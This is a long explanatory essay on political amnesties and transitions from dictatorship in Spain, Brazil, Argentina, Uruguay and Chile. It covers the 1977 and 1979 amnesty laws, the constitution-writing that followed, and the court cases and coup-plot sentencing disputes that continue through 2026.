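The new parliament took up the rest of the amnesty almost at once. UCD, the Socialists, the Communists, the Basque and Catalan nationalists and the smaller groups tabled the bill together (Congreso de los Diputados, *Sesión Plenaria núm. 11*, 1977). Congress passed it on 14 October by 296 votes to two, with AP abstaining.

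The law pardoned different acts depending on when they took place:

| Date of the act | What the amnesty covered |
|---|---|
| Before 15 December 1976, the day of the referendum | All politically motivated acts, whatever their result, including killings |
| From then until 15 June 1977, the day of the election | The same, if the aim was also to restore liberties or win regional autonomy |
| From then until 6 October 1977 | The same, if the act involved no serious violence against people |

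The 1977 amnesty law also annulled penalties for illegal strikes and gave dismissed workers a right to reinstatement. Two further clauses gave amnesty to officials and police officers for crimes committed while investigating and prosecuting the acts the law covered, and for violations of people's rights. Few speakers in the debate discussed these clauses.

The left had reasons to accept those clauses. It wanted the remaining prisoners out, and the last of them left jail by the end of the year. The Communists had called for "national reconciliation" since 1956. Marcelino Camacho, the leader of Comisiones Obreras, who had spent years in Franco's prisons, told Congress that the Communists had buried their dead and their grudges. The left also had no means of putting the police on trial, since the dictatorship's officers and judges were still in their posts.

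The army kept an exception to the amnesty, under which officers it had expelled for belonging to a clandestine democratic group could not return to the ranks until a 1986 law allowed it. The amnesty also did not bring peace to the Basque Country, where the armed separatist group ETA killed more people in each of the next three years than in any year before.

### Writing the constitution

The government at first asked its justice minister, Landelino Lavilla, to draft a constitution. González replied that the Cortes could do the work themselves, and Suárez gave way. Congress gave the drafting to a committee of seven: three from UCD and one each from the Socialists, the Communists, AP and the joint group of Basque and Catalan nationalists. The Socialists gave up a second seat, which kept out a rival socialist party and made room for the nationalists. The nationalists' seat went to a Catalan,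 Miquel Roca, so the Basque Nationalist Party (PNV) had none.

The seven drafters met behind closed doors from August 1977 and published a first draft in January 1978. When the full parliamentary committee began its debate in May, UCD and AP at first outvoted the left on one article after another, and the Socialists threatened to withdraw. Then Fernando Abril Martorell for UCD and Alfonso Guerra for the Socialists met in a Madrid restaurant and settled some two dozen articles in a night. The parties kept resolving disputes over schools, strikes and the electoral system in private meetings, and then voted in committee as they had agreed. Miguel Herrero, one of the seven, later claimed that they had done 90 per cent of the work before this stage, but the rest included the questions on which the constitution could have failed.

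No party forced a separate referendum on the monarchy. In an interview recorded in 1995 and broadcast in 2016, Suárez said that polls had shown the king would lose one, so he had put the words "king" and "monarchy" into the Law for Political Reform. In 1976, voters who wanted free elections therefore had to accept the monarchy too.

The status of the regions caused the worst dispute. Article 2 proclaims the "indissoluble unity of the Spanish Nation" and in the same sentence guarantees autonomy to its "nationalities and regions", without naming them. Jordi Solé Tura, the Communist on the committee, recalled that a messenger from the Moncloa had brought the wording, with a warning that it needed military approval. The text provided a fast and a slow route to self-government and left each region's powers to later negotiation. Catalan nationalists could read "nationalities" as recognition of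 their nation, while UCD could tell the generals that the text recognised only one nation. Without this ambiguity there would probably have been no agreement, but judges then had to settle questions the politicians had left open.

On 31 October 1978 Congress approved the constitution with six votes against, five of them from AP. The PNV's deputies did not vote for it because it recognized the historic rights of the Basque provinces only within its own framework, while the PNV held that those rights predated any Spanish constitution. In the referendum of 6 December, turnout was 67.1 per cent and 87.9 per cent of voters approved the constitution, with a higher share in Catalonia. In the Basque Country, where the PNV called for abstention, 55 per cent of the electorate did not vote, and only about three in ten registered voters approved the constitution. The following year, Basque voters approved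 a statute of autonomy by a large majority on a turnout of 59 per cent.

### The coup of 1981 and the amendments

On 23 February 1981 Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and more than 200 civil guards seized Congress while it was voting on a new prime minister, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. The king ordered the army to stay loyal and went on television that night, and the plotters gave up the next day. Before surrendering, they obtained a promise that no one of lieutenant's rank or below would face charges. It became known as the "pact of the bonnet" because they signed it on a car. A military court still tried eight lieutenants, but acquitted them because they had obeyed orders. Tejero and General Alfonso Armada, who had both signed the promise, were sentenced to 30 years in prison.

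Millions of people marched for the constitution days after the coup, and politicians made concessions to keep the army calm. UCD and the Socialists agreed that summer to slow and standardize the transfer of powers to the regions, although the Constitutional Court later struck down much of the resulting law. The unions signed a pact accepting, for the first time in writing, that negotiated wages might not keep up with prices.

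Parliament has rarely amended the constitution. In 1992 it let citizens of other European states stand in local elections, in 2011 it gave debt repayment priority in the budget, and in 2024 it replaced an offensive word for disabled people. The two main parties passed the 2011 amendment within a few weeks and without a referendum. An ordinary amendment needs three-fifths of each chamber. Changes to the monarchy, the unity of Spain or fundamental rights need two-thirds of each chamber, the dissolution of parliament, the same majority in the new parliament, and a referendum. This stricter procedure covers the agreements that the parties found hardest to reach in 1978.

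### Catalonia and the second amnesty

The ambiguity over the regions lasted until politicians tried to resolve it in the 2000s. In 2006 Catalan voters approved a new statute whose preamble described Catalonia as a nation. The conservative People's Party, AP's successor, challenged it, and in 2010 the Constitutional Court struck out parts of the text and ruled that the word "nation" had no legal force. Support for independence grew quickly. In October 2017 the Catalan government held a referendum that the court had forbidden, and the Catalan parliament declared independence. The national government dismissed the Catalan government, and the Supreme Court later sent nine independence leaders to prison. The national government pardoned them in 2021.

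After the 2023 election, the Socialist prime minister Pedro Sánchez needed the votes of Carles Puigdemont's party to stay in office, and the party demanded an amnesty in return. The bill, *Ley de amnistía* (2023), cited the 1977 law as its most important precedent. The resemblance is limited, since nearly the whole Congress voted for the 1977 law, whereas the new bill passed in 2024 by 177 votes to 172.

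The courts have so far upheld most of the amnesty law. On 16 July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice found that it neither harmed EU interests nor breached the EU directive on terrorism, according to Europa Press' *El TJUE avala la ley de amnistía* (2026). Puigdemont had still not benefited, because the Supreme Court had refused to apply the amnesty to the embezzlement charge against him. El Español's *Última hora política, en directo* (2026) reported that his appeal to the Constitutional Court was still undecided.

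### Attempts to prosecute Franco-era crimes

Judges have enforced the 1977 amnesty more consistently than any other part of the settlement. In 2008 the investigating judge Baltasar Garzón opened a case on more than 114,000 people who had disappeared during the war and the dictatorship. A right-wing group accused him of knowingly ignoring the amnesty. The Supreme Court acquitted him in 2012 but held that he was wrong to open the case. Victims had meanwhile turned to a court in Buenos Aires, which claimed jurisdiction over crimes against humanity wherever they took place. Spain refused to extradite the former officials the court sought, including Rodolfo Martín Villa, who had been interior minister under Suárez and had helped build UCD. The Argentine judge charged him in 2021, but an appeal court overturned the decision within months.

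Parliament changed its position gradually. A 2007 law called the verdicts of Franco's political courts illegitimate but did not annul them, and it left families to search for their dead with public subsidies. The Democratic Memory Law of 2022 annulled the verdicts and made the state responsible for the searches. It also required judges to apply all laws, expressly including the amnesty, in line with international law, which does not allow amnesties or time limits for torture and crimes against humanity.

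Judges have continued to close cases. In February 2026 United Nations human rights experts wrote to the government about 18 complaints that victims had filed since the 2022 law. According to Infobae's *La ONU advierte a España por la falta de investigación judicial* (2026), Spain confirmed in its reply that its courts dismissed such cases because of the amnesty, time limits and the rule against applying criminal law retroactively. Borraz's *Un denunciante de torturas en el franquismo, ante el juez* (2026) reports that in June a judge heard Carlos Serrano, a former member of the student opposition who says that police tortured him. In October another alleged victim, Benito Láiz Castro, filed a complaint, according to Público's *Presentan una nueva querella por torturas de la Policía franquista* (2026).

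Some jurists think judges have stretched the amnesty too far. *Releyendo la Ley de Amnistía de 1977* (2023) argues that its clauses on officials cover police abuse of dissidents in the 1960s and 1970s, not crimes of the civil war or the early dictatorship. On that reading, the amnesty did not bar Garzón from investigating the wartime killings. The argument does not help Serrano, because the clauses would still cover police abuse of dissidents, including abuse by the torturers most likely to be alive, who served in the regime's last years.

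A Galician nationalist party, the BNG, asked the government in July 2026 whether it would repeal the amnesty. A 2017 attempt to exclude crimes against humanity from the amnesty failed because the People's Party, the Socialists and the liberal Ciudadanos voted against it, according to *Los socios exigen a Sánchez derogar la amnistía de la Transición* in OKdiario, an outlet hostile to Sánchez. The PNV, which had voted for the amnesty in 1977, was among the parties that wanted to change it. Repeal alone might achieve little. Prosecutors have filed nine appeals in such cases, and by the spring of 2026 judges had rejected three, all because too much time had passed, according to Infobae's *El Gobierno no tiene datos sobre la ausencia de investigación de crímenes* (2026).

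## Brazil since 1974: an opening controlled by the military

Brazil's generals began to loosen their rule in 1974, the year Portugal's dictatorship fell, but Brazilians did not directly elect a president until 1989. The armed forces had taken power in a coup in 1964. They kept a Congress with one pro-government party, ARENA, and one official opposition party, the MDB. A new general became president every few years. General Ernesto Geisel, who took office in March 1974, promised a "slow, gradual and secure" relaxation.

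Geisel was a soft-liner but not a democrat. According to a CIA memorandum that a Brazilian researcher made public in 2018, he agreed within weeks of taking office that the army could go on executing prisoners it considered dangerous. But he wanted to restore the chain of command, because the interrogation units were beginning to escape their superiors' control. After the journalist Vladimir Herzog and the metalworker Manoel Fiel Filho died in army custody in São Paulo within three months of each other, he dismissed the regional commander. In October 1977 he dismissed his army minister, Sylvio Frota, whom the hard-liners wanted as the next president. Geisel could then choose his own successor, General João Figueiredo. He also ended Institutional Act No. 5, effective January 1979. This 1968 decree had let presidents close Congress and had suspended habeas corpus in political cases.

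### Electoral rules and the opposition's gains

The government held elections throughout the opening and changed the rules when the results, or the likely results, went against it.

| Opposition gain or threat | What the government changed |
|---|---|
| In 1974 the MDB won 16 of the 22 Senate seats at stake | A 1976 law reduced television campaigning to candidates' photographs and short biographies. In April 1977 Geisel closed Congress for two weeks and decreed that electoral colleges would choose a third of the senators, and that an absolute majority could amend the constitution instead of two-thirds |
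| In 1978 the MDB won more votes than ARENA for the Senate | A 1979 law dissolved both parties and allowed new ones, which divided the opposition |
| Opposition parties prepared to ally in the 1982 elections | The government banned alliances and made voters choose one party for every office. In June 1982 it restored the two-thirds rule for amending the constitution |

Geisel had lowered the threshold for amending the constitution when ARENA could no longer reach two-thirds. Figueiredo's government raised it again when its party, now called the PDS, was about to lose its majority in the lower house. The opposition won most of that house's seats in 1982, along with ten of the 22 governorships at stake. But an electoral college controlled by the PDS still chose the president.

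### The amnesty of 1979

Prisoners' relatives had campaigned for an amnesty since 1975, and by 1978 they wanted it to be "broad, general and unrestricted". Figueiredo sent Congress a narrower bill, and the government's version prevailed in August 1979 by 206 votes to 201. It covered political crimes committed between 2 September 1961 and 15 August 1979, along with any crimes "connected" with them. It defined connected crimes as crimes of any kind related to political crimes or committed for political motives. The law excluded people already convicted of terrorism, robbery, kidnapping or attacks on people.

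Thousands of exiles came home, and most political prisoners soon went free. The amnesty law never mentioned soldiers or policemen, while Spain's amnesty of 1977 named officials. Judges nevertheless read "connected" crimes to include the torture and killing of the regime's opponents. Spain's amnesty also had the support of nearly every party in a freely elected parliament, whereas Brazil's came from a Congress in which the government owed much of its Senate majority to the 1977 decree. It is therefore hard to call the Brazilian law a pact, although many of its defenders do. The opposition badly wanted the exiles and prisoners freed to return to public life, but it could not have refused the part of the law that protected the regime's agents.

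### Strikes and the campaign for direct elections

In May 1978 workers at the Saab-Scania truck factory in São Bernardo, in the industrial belt around São Paulo, stopped their machines, and the strike spread to other plants. About half a million workers went on strike that year, and more than three million in 1979. Their best-known leader was Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a metalworker who founded the Workers' Party (PT) in 1980, according to Valora Analitik's *Atención*. The government responded to the first strikes with a law that adjusted wages twice a year instead of once. In 1980 it crushed a 41-day metalworkers' strike, removed the union's leaders and jailed Lula for a month.

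Geisel had begun the opening four years before the strikes, so the strikers did not make the generals leave. But they created a union movement and a party that the government had not planned for, and both pressed their demands when Congress wrote the constitution.

A larger movement began when a young deputy, Dante de Oliveira, proposed a constitutional amendment to elect the next president directly. Opposition governors, unions, the church and well-known artists and footballers organized rallies for it in the first months of 1984. Organizers claimed that a million or more people attended in Rio de Janeiro on 10 April and again in São Paulo six days later. Some later estimates are far lower, but these were the largest demonstrations Brazil had seen. Figueiredo placed Brasília under emergency measures when Congress voted on the amendment.

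On 25 April the amendment received 298 of the 320 votes it needed in the lower house, with 65 against, and more than a hundred deputies stayed away. Under the rule that Geisel had decreed in 1977, 240 votes would have been enough, but the amendment would still have had to pass the Senate, which the PDS controlled.

The crowds did not get the direct presidential election they had demanded, but 55 deputies from the governing party, the PDS, had voted for it, and the party soon broke apart. When the PDS nominated Paulo Maluf, a former governor of São Paulo, its dissidents allied with the main opposition party, the PMDB, behind Tancredo Neves, the moderate governor of Minas Gerais. Neves met senior officers and assured them that he would not seek revenge for the past. On 15 January 1985 he won by 480 votes to 180 in the electoral college the military had created. The PT boycotted the vote and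 forced out three deputies who took part.

Neves fell ill on the eve of his inauguration and died in April. His vice-president, José Sarney, became the first civilian president since 1964. Sarney had led the PDS, the military's party that the public had helped to defeat, until the previous June.

### The constitution of 1988

In November 1985 Congress passed an amendment that gave the next Congress the power to write a constitution. The bar association and many civic groups had wanted a separate assembly, elected only to write it. Instead, the deputies and senators elected in 1986 sat together with 23 senators elected in 1982. The amendment also repeated the amnesty for political and connected crimes, and this repetition became important in court 25 years later.

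The assembly opened in February 1987 without an official draft. It divided the work among 24 subcommittees, which held public hearings. Its rules let citizens propose an amendment if three organizations sponsored it and 30,000 voters signed it. Unions, churches, employers and indigenous organizations sent in 122 proposals with about 12 million signatures, though one person could sign several. The assembly accepted 83 of the proposals for debate.

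Public pressure helped produce a universal public health service, a broad right to strike, a working week of 44 hours instead of 48, rural workers' pensions equal to the minimum wage, and indigenous peoples' rights to their traditional lands. It failed where organized interests were strong. A petition for land reform carried more than a million signatures, but landowners won a clause that protected productive farms from expropriation. By the end of 1987 conservative members had formed a bloc, the Centrão, which changed the rules so that the committee's draft no longer stood by default when members contested it. Sarney lobbied hard and kept a strong presidency and a five-year term for himself.

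The armed forces also lobbied through the army minister, General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, and kept most of what they wanted. Article 142 makes them responsible for defending the country, guaranteeing the constitutional powers and, "on the initiative of any of these", maintaining law and order. Early proposals would have confined them to external defence. The law-and-order clause was a compromise that let them act inside Brazil, but only if a civilian authority asked. Each service also kept its own minister until 1999, and the military courts kept their jurisdiction.

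Congress has amended the constitution more than 130 times since, but it has barely changed the wording of Article 142. Some jurists and many of President Jair Bolsonaro's supporters came to read it as allowing the armed forces to arbitrate between the president, Congress and the courts. People camped outside barracks invoked this reading to ask for a coup before the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in 2024.

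### The amnesty in court

In 2008 the bar association asked the Supreme Court to rule that the amnesty did not protect torturers, and in 2010 the Court refused by seven votes to two. Eros Grau, who wrote the leading opinion and had himself been a prisoner of the dictatorship, held that the amnesty was part of the negotiated transition, that it covered both sides and that the 1985 amendment had carried it into the new constitutional order. His argument depends on treating the 1979 law as a bargain, but the law passed by five votes in a Congress with unelected senators, which counts against that view.

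Later that year the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose judgments Brazil has bound itself to obey, reached the opposite conclusion and held that the amnesty could not block investigation or punishment. The case concerned the Araguaia guerrillas, a rural communist group that the army destroyed between 1972 and 1974, hiding most of the bodies. Although Brazil had accepted the court's authority only in 1998, the judges said they could rule on the disappearances because a disappearance continues until someone establishes what happened to the victim. In 2018 the court ruled against Brazil again, this time for failing to prosecute anyone for Herzog's death, which it called a crime against humanity.

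Neither judgment changed what Brazilian courts did. In 2014 a truth commission named 377 officials as responsible for abuses, and federal prosecutors brought dozens of cases, but judges stopped most of them because of the amnesty or time limits. The only conviction came in 2021, when a São Paulo judge sentenced a retired police officer, Carlos Alberto Augusto, to two years and 11 months for kidnapping Edgar de Aquino Duarte, a former marine who disappeared in 1971. Exame's *Dino vota por afastar Lei de Anistia a crimes como ocultação* (2026) reports that an appeal court acquitted him because of the amnesty.

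That case reached the Supreme Court together with one from Araguaia. On 13 February 2026 Justice Flávio Dino voted to let both proceed. He argued that kidnapping and hiding a body continue for as long as the victim or the body is missing, so these crimes continued after the amnesty's cutoff date of 15 August 1979. Otherwise, he wrote, Congress would have given the offenders a kind of "credit" for future crimes (O Dia, *Dino vota por afastar Lei da Anistia para crimes permanentes*, 2026). If a majority adopted his rule, it would bind every lower court.

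Dino's reasoning resembles the Inter-American Court's on disappearances but does not overturn the 2010 ruling. Lício Maciel, one of the Araguaia defendants, is accused of killing three people in 1973 and hiding their remains, according to Brasil 247's *Moraes pede vista e julgamento da aplicação da Lei da Anistia*. Dino's rule would allow prosecution only on the second charge. It would not help the families of victims such as Herzog, whose body the army returned.

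Justice Alexandre de Moraes asked for more time on the day Dino voted, which suspended the case. According to *Dino vota para que anistia da ditadura não se aplique a ocultação* (2026), he had 90 working days. That period ended around the middle of the year, apparently without a ruling.

### The coup plot and the law on sentences

Lula narrowly defeated Bolsonaro, a former army captain, in the 2022 election. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Investigators concluded that Bolsonaro and several officers had planned to overturn the result, and that some of the officers had drawn up a plan to kill Lula and Justice Moraes. In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. It also sentenced three generals and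 a former navy commander to prison. Brazilian courts had never before punished officers of that rank for an attempted coup. The panel applied a law on crimes against democracy that Bolsonaro had signed in 2021. The defendants objected that Moraes, a target of the plot, had led the case.

His allies in Congress first sought an amnesty and then settled for shorter sentences. Under the resulting Law 15.402, judges no longer add together the penalties for attempting a coup and for trying to abolish democratic rule by force. They instead take the heavier penalty and raise it by a sixth to a half, according to Jovem Pan's *Moraes e Toffoli votam a favor da Lei da Dosimetria* (2026). Rioters who neither led nor financed the attack can have their sentences cut by one-third to two-thirds. Lula vetoed the bill, but Congress overrode him on 30 April 2026, by 318 to 144 in the lower house and 49 to 24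 in the Senate. Moraes suspended the law's use in the coup cases the day after it came into force, according to Exame's *Moraes e Toffoli votam favoravelmente à Lei da Dosimetria* (2026).

The presidential election of October 2026 could have led to a pardon for Jair Bolsonaro, which his son, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, had promised. Flávio led the first round, but Lula won the runoff with 51.8 per cent, a margin of about 4.4 million votes (MercoPress, *Lula wins Brazil’s presidency for a fourth time*, 2026). Flávio had said at least three times during the campaign that he would respect the result (Folha de Pernambuco, *Flávio Bolsonaro disse que respeitaria resultado das eleições ao menos três vezes*). He then refused to concede because a judge had extended voting by two hours, although his own campaign had also asked for longer hours. Voters cast only 34,393 votes in the extra time (O Dia,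 *Após fuga do Brasil, Flávio diz não se arrepender de nada*, 2026). Leaders of parties that had supported him accepted Lula's victory. So did the president of the electoral court, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court (Último Segundo, *Flávio critica Nunes Marques após vitória de Lula no TSE*, 2026). Flávio left for the United States after Moraes ordered him to hand over his passport in a money-laundering inquiry.

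On 4 December the full Supreme Court began to judge the law on sentences, and Moraes voted to uphold it. Critics had called it an "indirect amnesty", but he held that Congress may set the rules for calculating penalties. Two colleagues agreed with him that day, according to Veja's *STF*. Six votes were needed, according to Exame, and the judges had until 15 December. Veja's *Voto de Moraes abre caminho para reduzir pena de Bolsonaro* describes the vote as a change of position and says the Court had come under pressure since May, partly because voters had elected a Senate with a majority open to impeaching its judges.

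In the same opinion, Moraes wrote that any amnesty or pardon for the coup attempt, even a partial one, would be unconstitutional, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Lei da Dosimetria*. Whether the other judges accept that part may matter more than the length of the sentences. Prado (2026), in *STF começa hoje a julgar dosimetria e definir alcance da redução*, reports that Sóstenes Cavalcante, who leads Bolsonaro's Liberal Party in the lower house, now wants an amnesty for everyone convicted, because most of those who would gain from shorter sentences have nearly finished their time in closed prison. Lula would veto an amnesty, but Congress can override a veto with an absolute majority in each chamber, and supporters of the sentencing law comfortably exceeded that in April. The Liberal Party will have the largest bloc in both chambers next year. If Congress overrode the veto, the Court would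 probably decide whether the amnesty stood.

### Whether impunity made the plot likelier

Many Brazilian jurists and politicians blame the 1979 amnesty for the 2022 plot, arguing that officers who had never seen a colleague punished had little reason to fear punishment themselves. An earlier case offers some support for this view. In the 1950s President Juscelino Kubitschek pardoned air force officers who had rebelled against him, and some of them went on to support the 1964 coup. The plot also had personal links to the dictatorship. General Augusto Heleno, whom the Court sentenced to 21 years, had served as a young officer on the staff of Sylvio Frota, the minister Geisel dismissed. In 2016 Jair Bolsonaro dedicated his vote to impeach President Dilma Rousseff to the late Colonel Carlos Brilhante Ustra, who had run the São Paulo interrogation centre where she was a prisoner. The amnesty had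 kept Ustra out of prison, and he died without a criminal conviction.

But the amnesty was also in force between 1985 and 2018, when Brazil had no coup attempt despite hyperinflation and the removal of two presidents. Because the amnesty hardly changed in 40 years, it cannot by itself explain why officers plotted in 2022. More immediate causes were a president who wanted to stay in office, the thousands of military men he had placed in civilian posts, and his supporters' reading of Article 142. The commanders of the army and the air force, who had made their careers under the same amnesty, testified that they had refused to take part.

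The truth commission's attempt at accountability may also have fed the officers' hostility. General Eduardo Villas Bôas, who commanded the army from 2015 to 2019, later called the commission a stab in the back. He may have felt this so strongly because nobody had challenged the army's account of its past for so long, in which case the amnesty is partly to blame. But trials in the 1980s, when civilian government was weak, could have provoked a revolt, as they did in Argentina.

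The amnesty was therefore more plausibly a background condition than a cause of the plot. It left the same men in the barracks and the academies, where they kept teaching that 1964 had saved the country. The convictions of 2025 will eventually provide better evidence of whether punishment deters such plots, but the election of 2026 was a poor first test because Flávio Bolsonaro, who rejected the result much as his father had, did not command the armed forces.

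## Argentina, Uruguay and Chile: amnesty or prosecution for military rulers

Military rulers who have tortured and killed their opponents have reason to stay in power, because their successors may put them on trial. A promise not to prosecute them should persuade them to leave sooner. But the rulers give up power at once, while their successors have to keep the promise for as long as the officers live. The promise binds only while somebody can punish or prevent a breach, such as an army that might revolt or a party with enough seats to block a repeal.

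The armed forces of Argentina, Uruguay and Chile took power between 1973 and 1976 and gave it up in 1983, 1985 and 1990. Argentina's rulers left without an agreement, Uruguay's negotiated one, and Chile's had decreed their own amnesty long before they left. Courts in all three countries have since sent officers to prison.

### Argentina: trials, revolts and pardons

Argentina's forces surrendered to Britain in the Falkland Islands on 14 June 1982, and President Leopoldo Galtieri, a general, lost power within days. In November his successor, General Reynaldo Bignone, asked the political parties to agree terms for a handover. He wanted them not to pursue the question of the disappeared, people whom the security forces had kidnapped and secretly killed. The parties refused, so the military decreed an amnesty for itself in September 1983, five weeks before the election.

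The Peronist candidate, Ítalo Luder, argued that repealing the amnesty could not undo its legal effects. Raúl Alfonsín of the Radical Party promised to annul the amnesty and won with 52 per cent of the vote. Congress annulled it before the end of the year.

Alfonsín wanted few trials. He ordered the prosecution of the nine commanders who had sat in the first three juntas, along with several guerrilla leaders, and hoped to spare officers who had only followed orders. He gave the commanders' case to a military court first so that the armed forces could punish their own, but after months of delay the court declared the commanders' orders unobjectionable. Civilian judges took over and heard more than 800 witnesses between April and August 1985. In December they sentenced General Jorge Videla and Admiral Emilio Massera to life in prison and three other commanders to between four and a half and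 17 years. They acquitted four, including Galtieri. The judges also called for the investigation of officers who had run the repression in the provinces, which was more than Alfonsín had planned.

In December 1986 Congress passed the Full Stop law, which gave courts 60 days to summon further suspects. Alfonsín expected this to end most cases, but judges worked through their summer holidays and summoned hundreds of officers. At Easter 1987 one of them, Major Ernesto Barreiro, refused to appear in court, and Lieutenant Colonel Aldo Rico occupied the infantry school outside Buenos Aires to protest the trials. Huge crowds came out to defend the government. The troops Alfonsín sent against Rico advanced so slowly that he had no usable force, so he flew to the base himself to talk the rebels into surrendering. In June Congress passed the Due Obedience law, which presumed that most officers below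 the rank of colonel had merely followed orders. Alfonsín denied having made a deal with the rebels, and he had wanted such a limit from the start. The crowds had shown that a coup would have little support, but they could not make the army hand over suspects.

Officers revolted twice more in 1988. Carlos Menem, a Peronist whom the dictatorship had imprisoned for years, became president in 1989 and pardoned nearly 300 people that October, both officers and guerrillas. On 3 December 1990 loyal troops crushed a fourth revolt, and at the end of the month Menem pardoned Videla, Massera and the other commanders still in prison. Fear of the army cannot fully explain those last pardons, because he issued them just after the army had shown it would obey him.

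The Due Obedience law did not cover rape or the theft of children, and lawyers used the exception for child theft to reopen the other cases. The policeman Julio Simón could be tried for taking a baby but not for torturing her disappeared parents. In 2001 a judge in his case ruled both amnesty laws unconstitutional. Congress annulled them in August 2003 with the support of President Néstor Kirchner, and the Supreme Court upheld the annulment in 2005. The Court had already ruled in 2004 that crimes against humanity have no time limit, and in 2007 it struck down pardons granted to officers, according to La Voz de San Justo's *A 50 años de la dictadura militar* (2026). By then the armed forces had lost conscription and much of their budget, and no officer could credibly threaten a revolt.

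By 16 June 2026, courts had convicted 1,245 people and acquitted 250 in the trials that followed the reopening, according to the prosecutors' official record, the Procuraduría de Crímenes contra la Humanidad's *Estado actual del proceso de juzgamiento de crímenes contra la humanidad* (2026). Prosecutors had investigated 3,902 people, of whom 1,791 had died. Only 519 were in detention, 440 of them at home. Rape could always be prosecuted, but only 17 per cent of the verdicts up to March 2026 recognized sexual violence, according to C5N's *Por qué la Justicia tardó 48 años en condenar la violencia sexual* (2026). One reason was that judges long disagreed over whether an officer could be guilty of a rape that another man had committed, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that he could.

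The trials continue under President Javier Milei. Grainger (2026), in *Trials into crimes against humanity press on amid political tensions*, describes concern that his government's criticism, slow courts and ageing suspects could weaken them. On 27 November 2026 a court in Mar del Plata sentenced 15 former officers to life for crimes against 119 people. All 15 already had life sentences, according to Infobae's *Condenaron a prisión perpetua a 15 exintegrantes del Ejército* (2026). The trial had opened two years earlier with 20 defendants, but one died and the court excused others because of ill health.

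### Uruguay: an unwritten promise and two popular votes

Uruguay's military rulers held a referendum in 1980 on a constitution that would have given them a permanent share of power, and 57 per cent of voters rejected it. Talks with the parties broke down in 1983. That November, several hundred thousand of the country's three million people gathered in Montevideo to demand free elections.

On 3 August 1984, Uruguay's military commanders reached an agreement at the Naval Club in Montevideo with the Colorado Party, the small Civic Union and the Broad Front, a left-wing coalition. The National Party, usually called the Blancos, refused to take part because the military had jailed its leader, Wilson Ferreira Aldunate, when he returned from exile in June. The agreement kept him out of the election, which helped the Colorados. The Broad Front's leader, Líber Seregni, was also barred from running,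 but the coalition signed because it regained its legal status. The armed forces gained an advisory security council and a say in the choice of their commanders, but both arrangements lapsed after about a year.

The agreement did not mention trials, and participants have since disagreed over whether the politicians made an unwritten promise about them. Julio María Sanguinetti, who had negotiated for the Colorados, won the election in November. In March 1985 the new parliament freed the remaining political prisoners but offered soldiers no amnesty. Victims filed complaints, and judges began to summon officers. The army commander, General Hugo Medina, locked the summonses in his safe.

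On 22 December 1986, just before the first officers were due in court, Uruguay's parliament passed the expiry law, under which the state gave up its power to punish soldiers and policemen for politically motivated crimes committed before March 1985. In the first article, legislators attributed this to the "logic of events" set in motion by the 1984 Naval Club agreement, treating immunity as an obligation even though the agreement had not included it. Ferreira had refused to sign the agreement, but he and most of his party voted or argued for the law because they feared a confrontation with the army.

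Opponents of Uruguay's amnesty law collected signatures from a quarter of the electorate to force a referendum. In April 1989 about 57 per cent of those casting valid votes chose to keep the law, after a campaign in which many people feared how the army would react if it was overturned. In October 2009, when a coup was no longer a realistic prospect, a proposed constitutional amendment to annul the law won 48 per cent, two points short of passing. The only ballot slip was for "yes", so voters who ignored the question counted against the change.

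By 2009 Uruguay's amnesty law was already failing to protect some officers. It required judges to ask the president whether a case fell within it, and the Colorado and Blanco presidents had nearly always said yes. Tabaré Vázquez, who became the Broad Front's first president in 2005, began to exclude some cases. In 2009 a judge sentenced General Gregorio Álvarez, the last military president, to 25 years in prison for murders linked to the repression of Uruguayans in Argentina, according to Observatorio Luz Ibarburu's *Condenados* (2024).

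The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in February 2011 that the expiry law was invalid and that neither popular vote had made it legitimate, because a majority cannot give up victims' right to justice on their behalf. That October parliament restored the state's power to prosecute, although the Supreme Court struck out parts of the new law in 2013. Defenders of the expiry law could point out that it was the only amnesty in the region that citizens had twice had the chance to remove. But even if a majority could give up victims' right to justice, the 1989 vote is weak evidence of consent, because voters feared the officers whom the law protected.

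### Chile: how judges narrowed the 1978 decree

General Augusto Pinochet's government issued its amnesty in April 1978, 12 years before it left office. The decree covered crimes committed between the coup of 11 September 1973 and 10 March 1978, the period in which state agents killed most of the dictatorship's victims. Under pressure from the United States, the government excluded the 1976 murder of Orlando Letelier, a former minister whom Pinochet's agents killed in Washington.

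Chile's elected governments could not repeal the amnesty decree after 1990 because the dictatorship's constitution gave the political right a blocking vote in the Senate. Pinochet also remained commander of the army until 1998, and he twice put troops on alert or on the streets in protest at investigations. The Supreme Court upheld the decree in 1990. President Patricio Aylwin responded by asking judges to find out what had happened to each victim before they applied the amnesty, so many cases stayed open.

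Judges then got round the decree by treating cases where nobody had found the victim's body as kidnappings that had continued beyond March 1978, much as Justice Dino would argue in Brazil in 2026. The army's secrecy about the bodies, which had protected it, now left its officers open to prosecution. Chile's Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1999, the year after Pinochet gave up his command and British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge.

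This reasoning did not help families who had recovered a body. In 2006 the Inter-American Court ruled on one such killing, the 1973 shooting of the teacher Luis Almonacid, and held that no amnesty could cover crimes against humanity. Chile's Supreme Court adopted the same view within months. Judges stopped applying the amnesty decree, although Congress had not repealed it.

Many officers still received light sentences because judges treated the passage of time as a mitigating circumstance, a practice known as half-prescription. The Supreme Court ended this practice on 2 January 2026 to comply with another Inter-American judgment, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Poder Judicial marcó enero con fallos clave en derechos humanos* (2026).

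### Chile in 2026: releases without an amnesty

José Antonio Kast, who had campaigned for Pinochet in the 1988 plebiscite on his rule, became president of Chile in March 2026. A week earlier, the Senate had voted 23 to 22 to approve in principle a bill that would let older prisoners with terminal illness or severe disability serve their sentences at home. According to El País' *Chile discute una ley que posibilita que los violadores de derechos humanos* (2026), 365 of the 738 convicted prisoners over 70 were in prison for crimes against humanity. Infobae's *Polémica en Chile por ley que busca suspender o conmutar penas* (2026) reported that the former prosecutor Carlos Gajardo called the bill a disguised full stop law and objected that terminally ill prisoners could already move to home detention.

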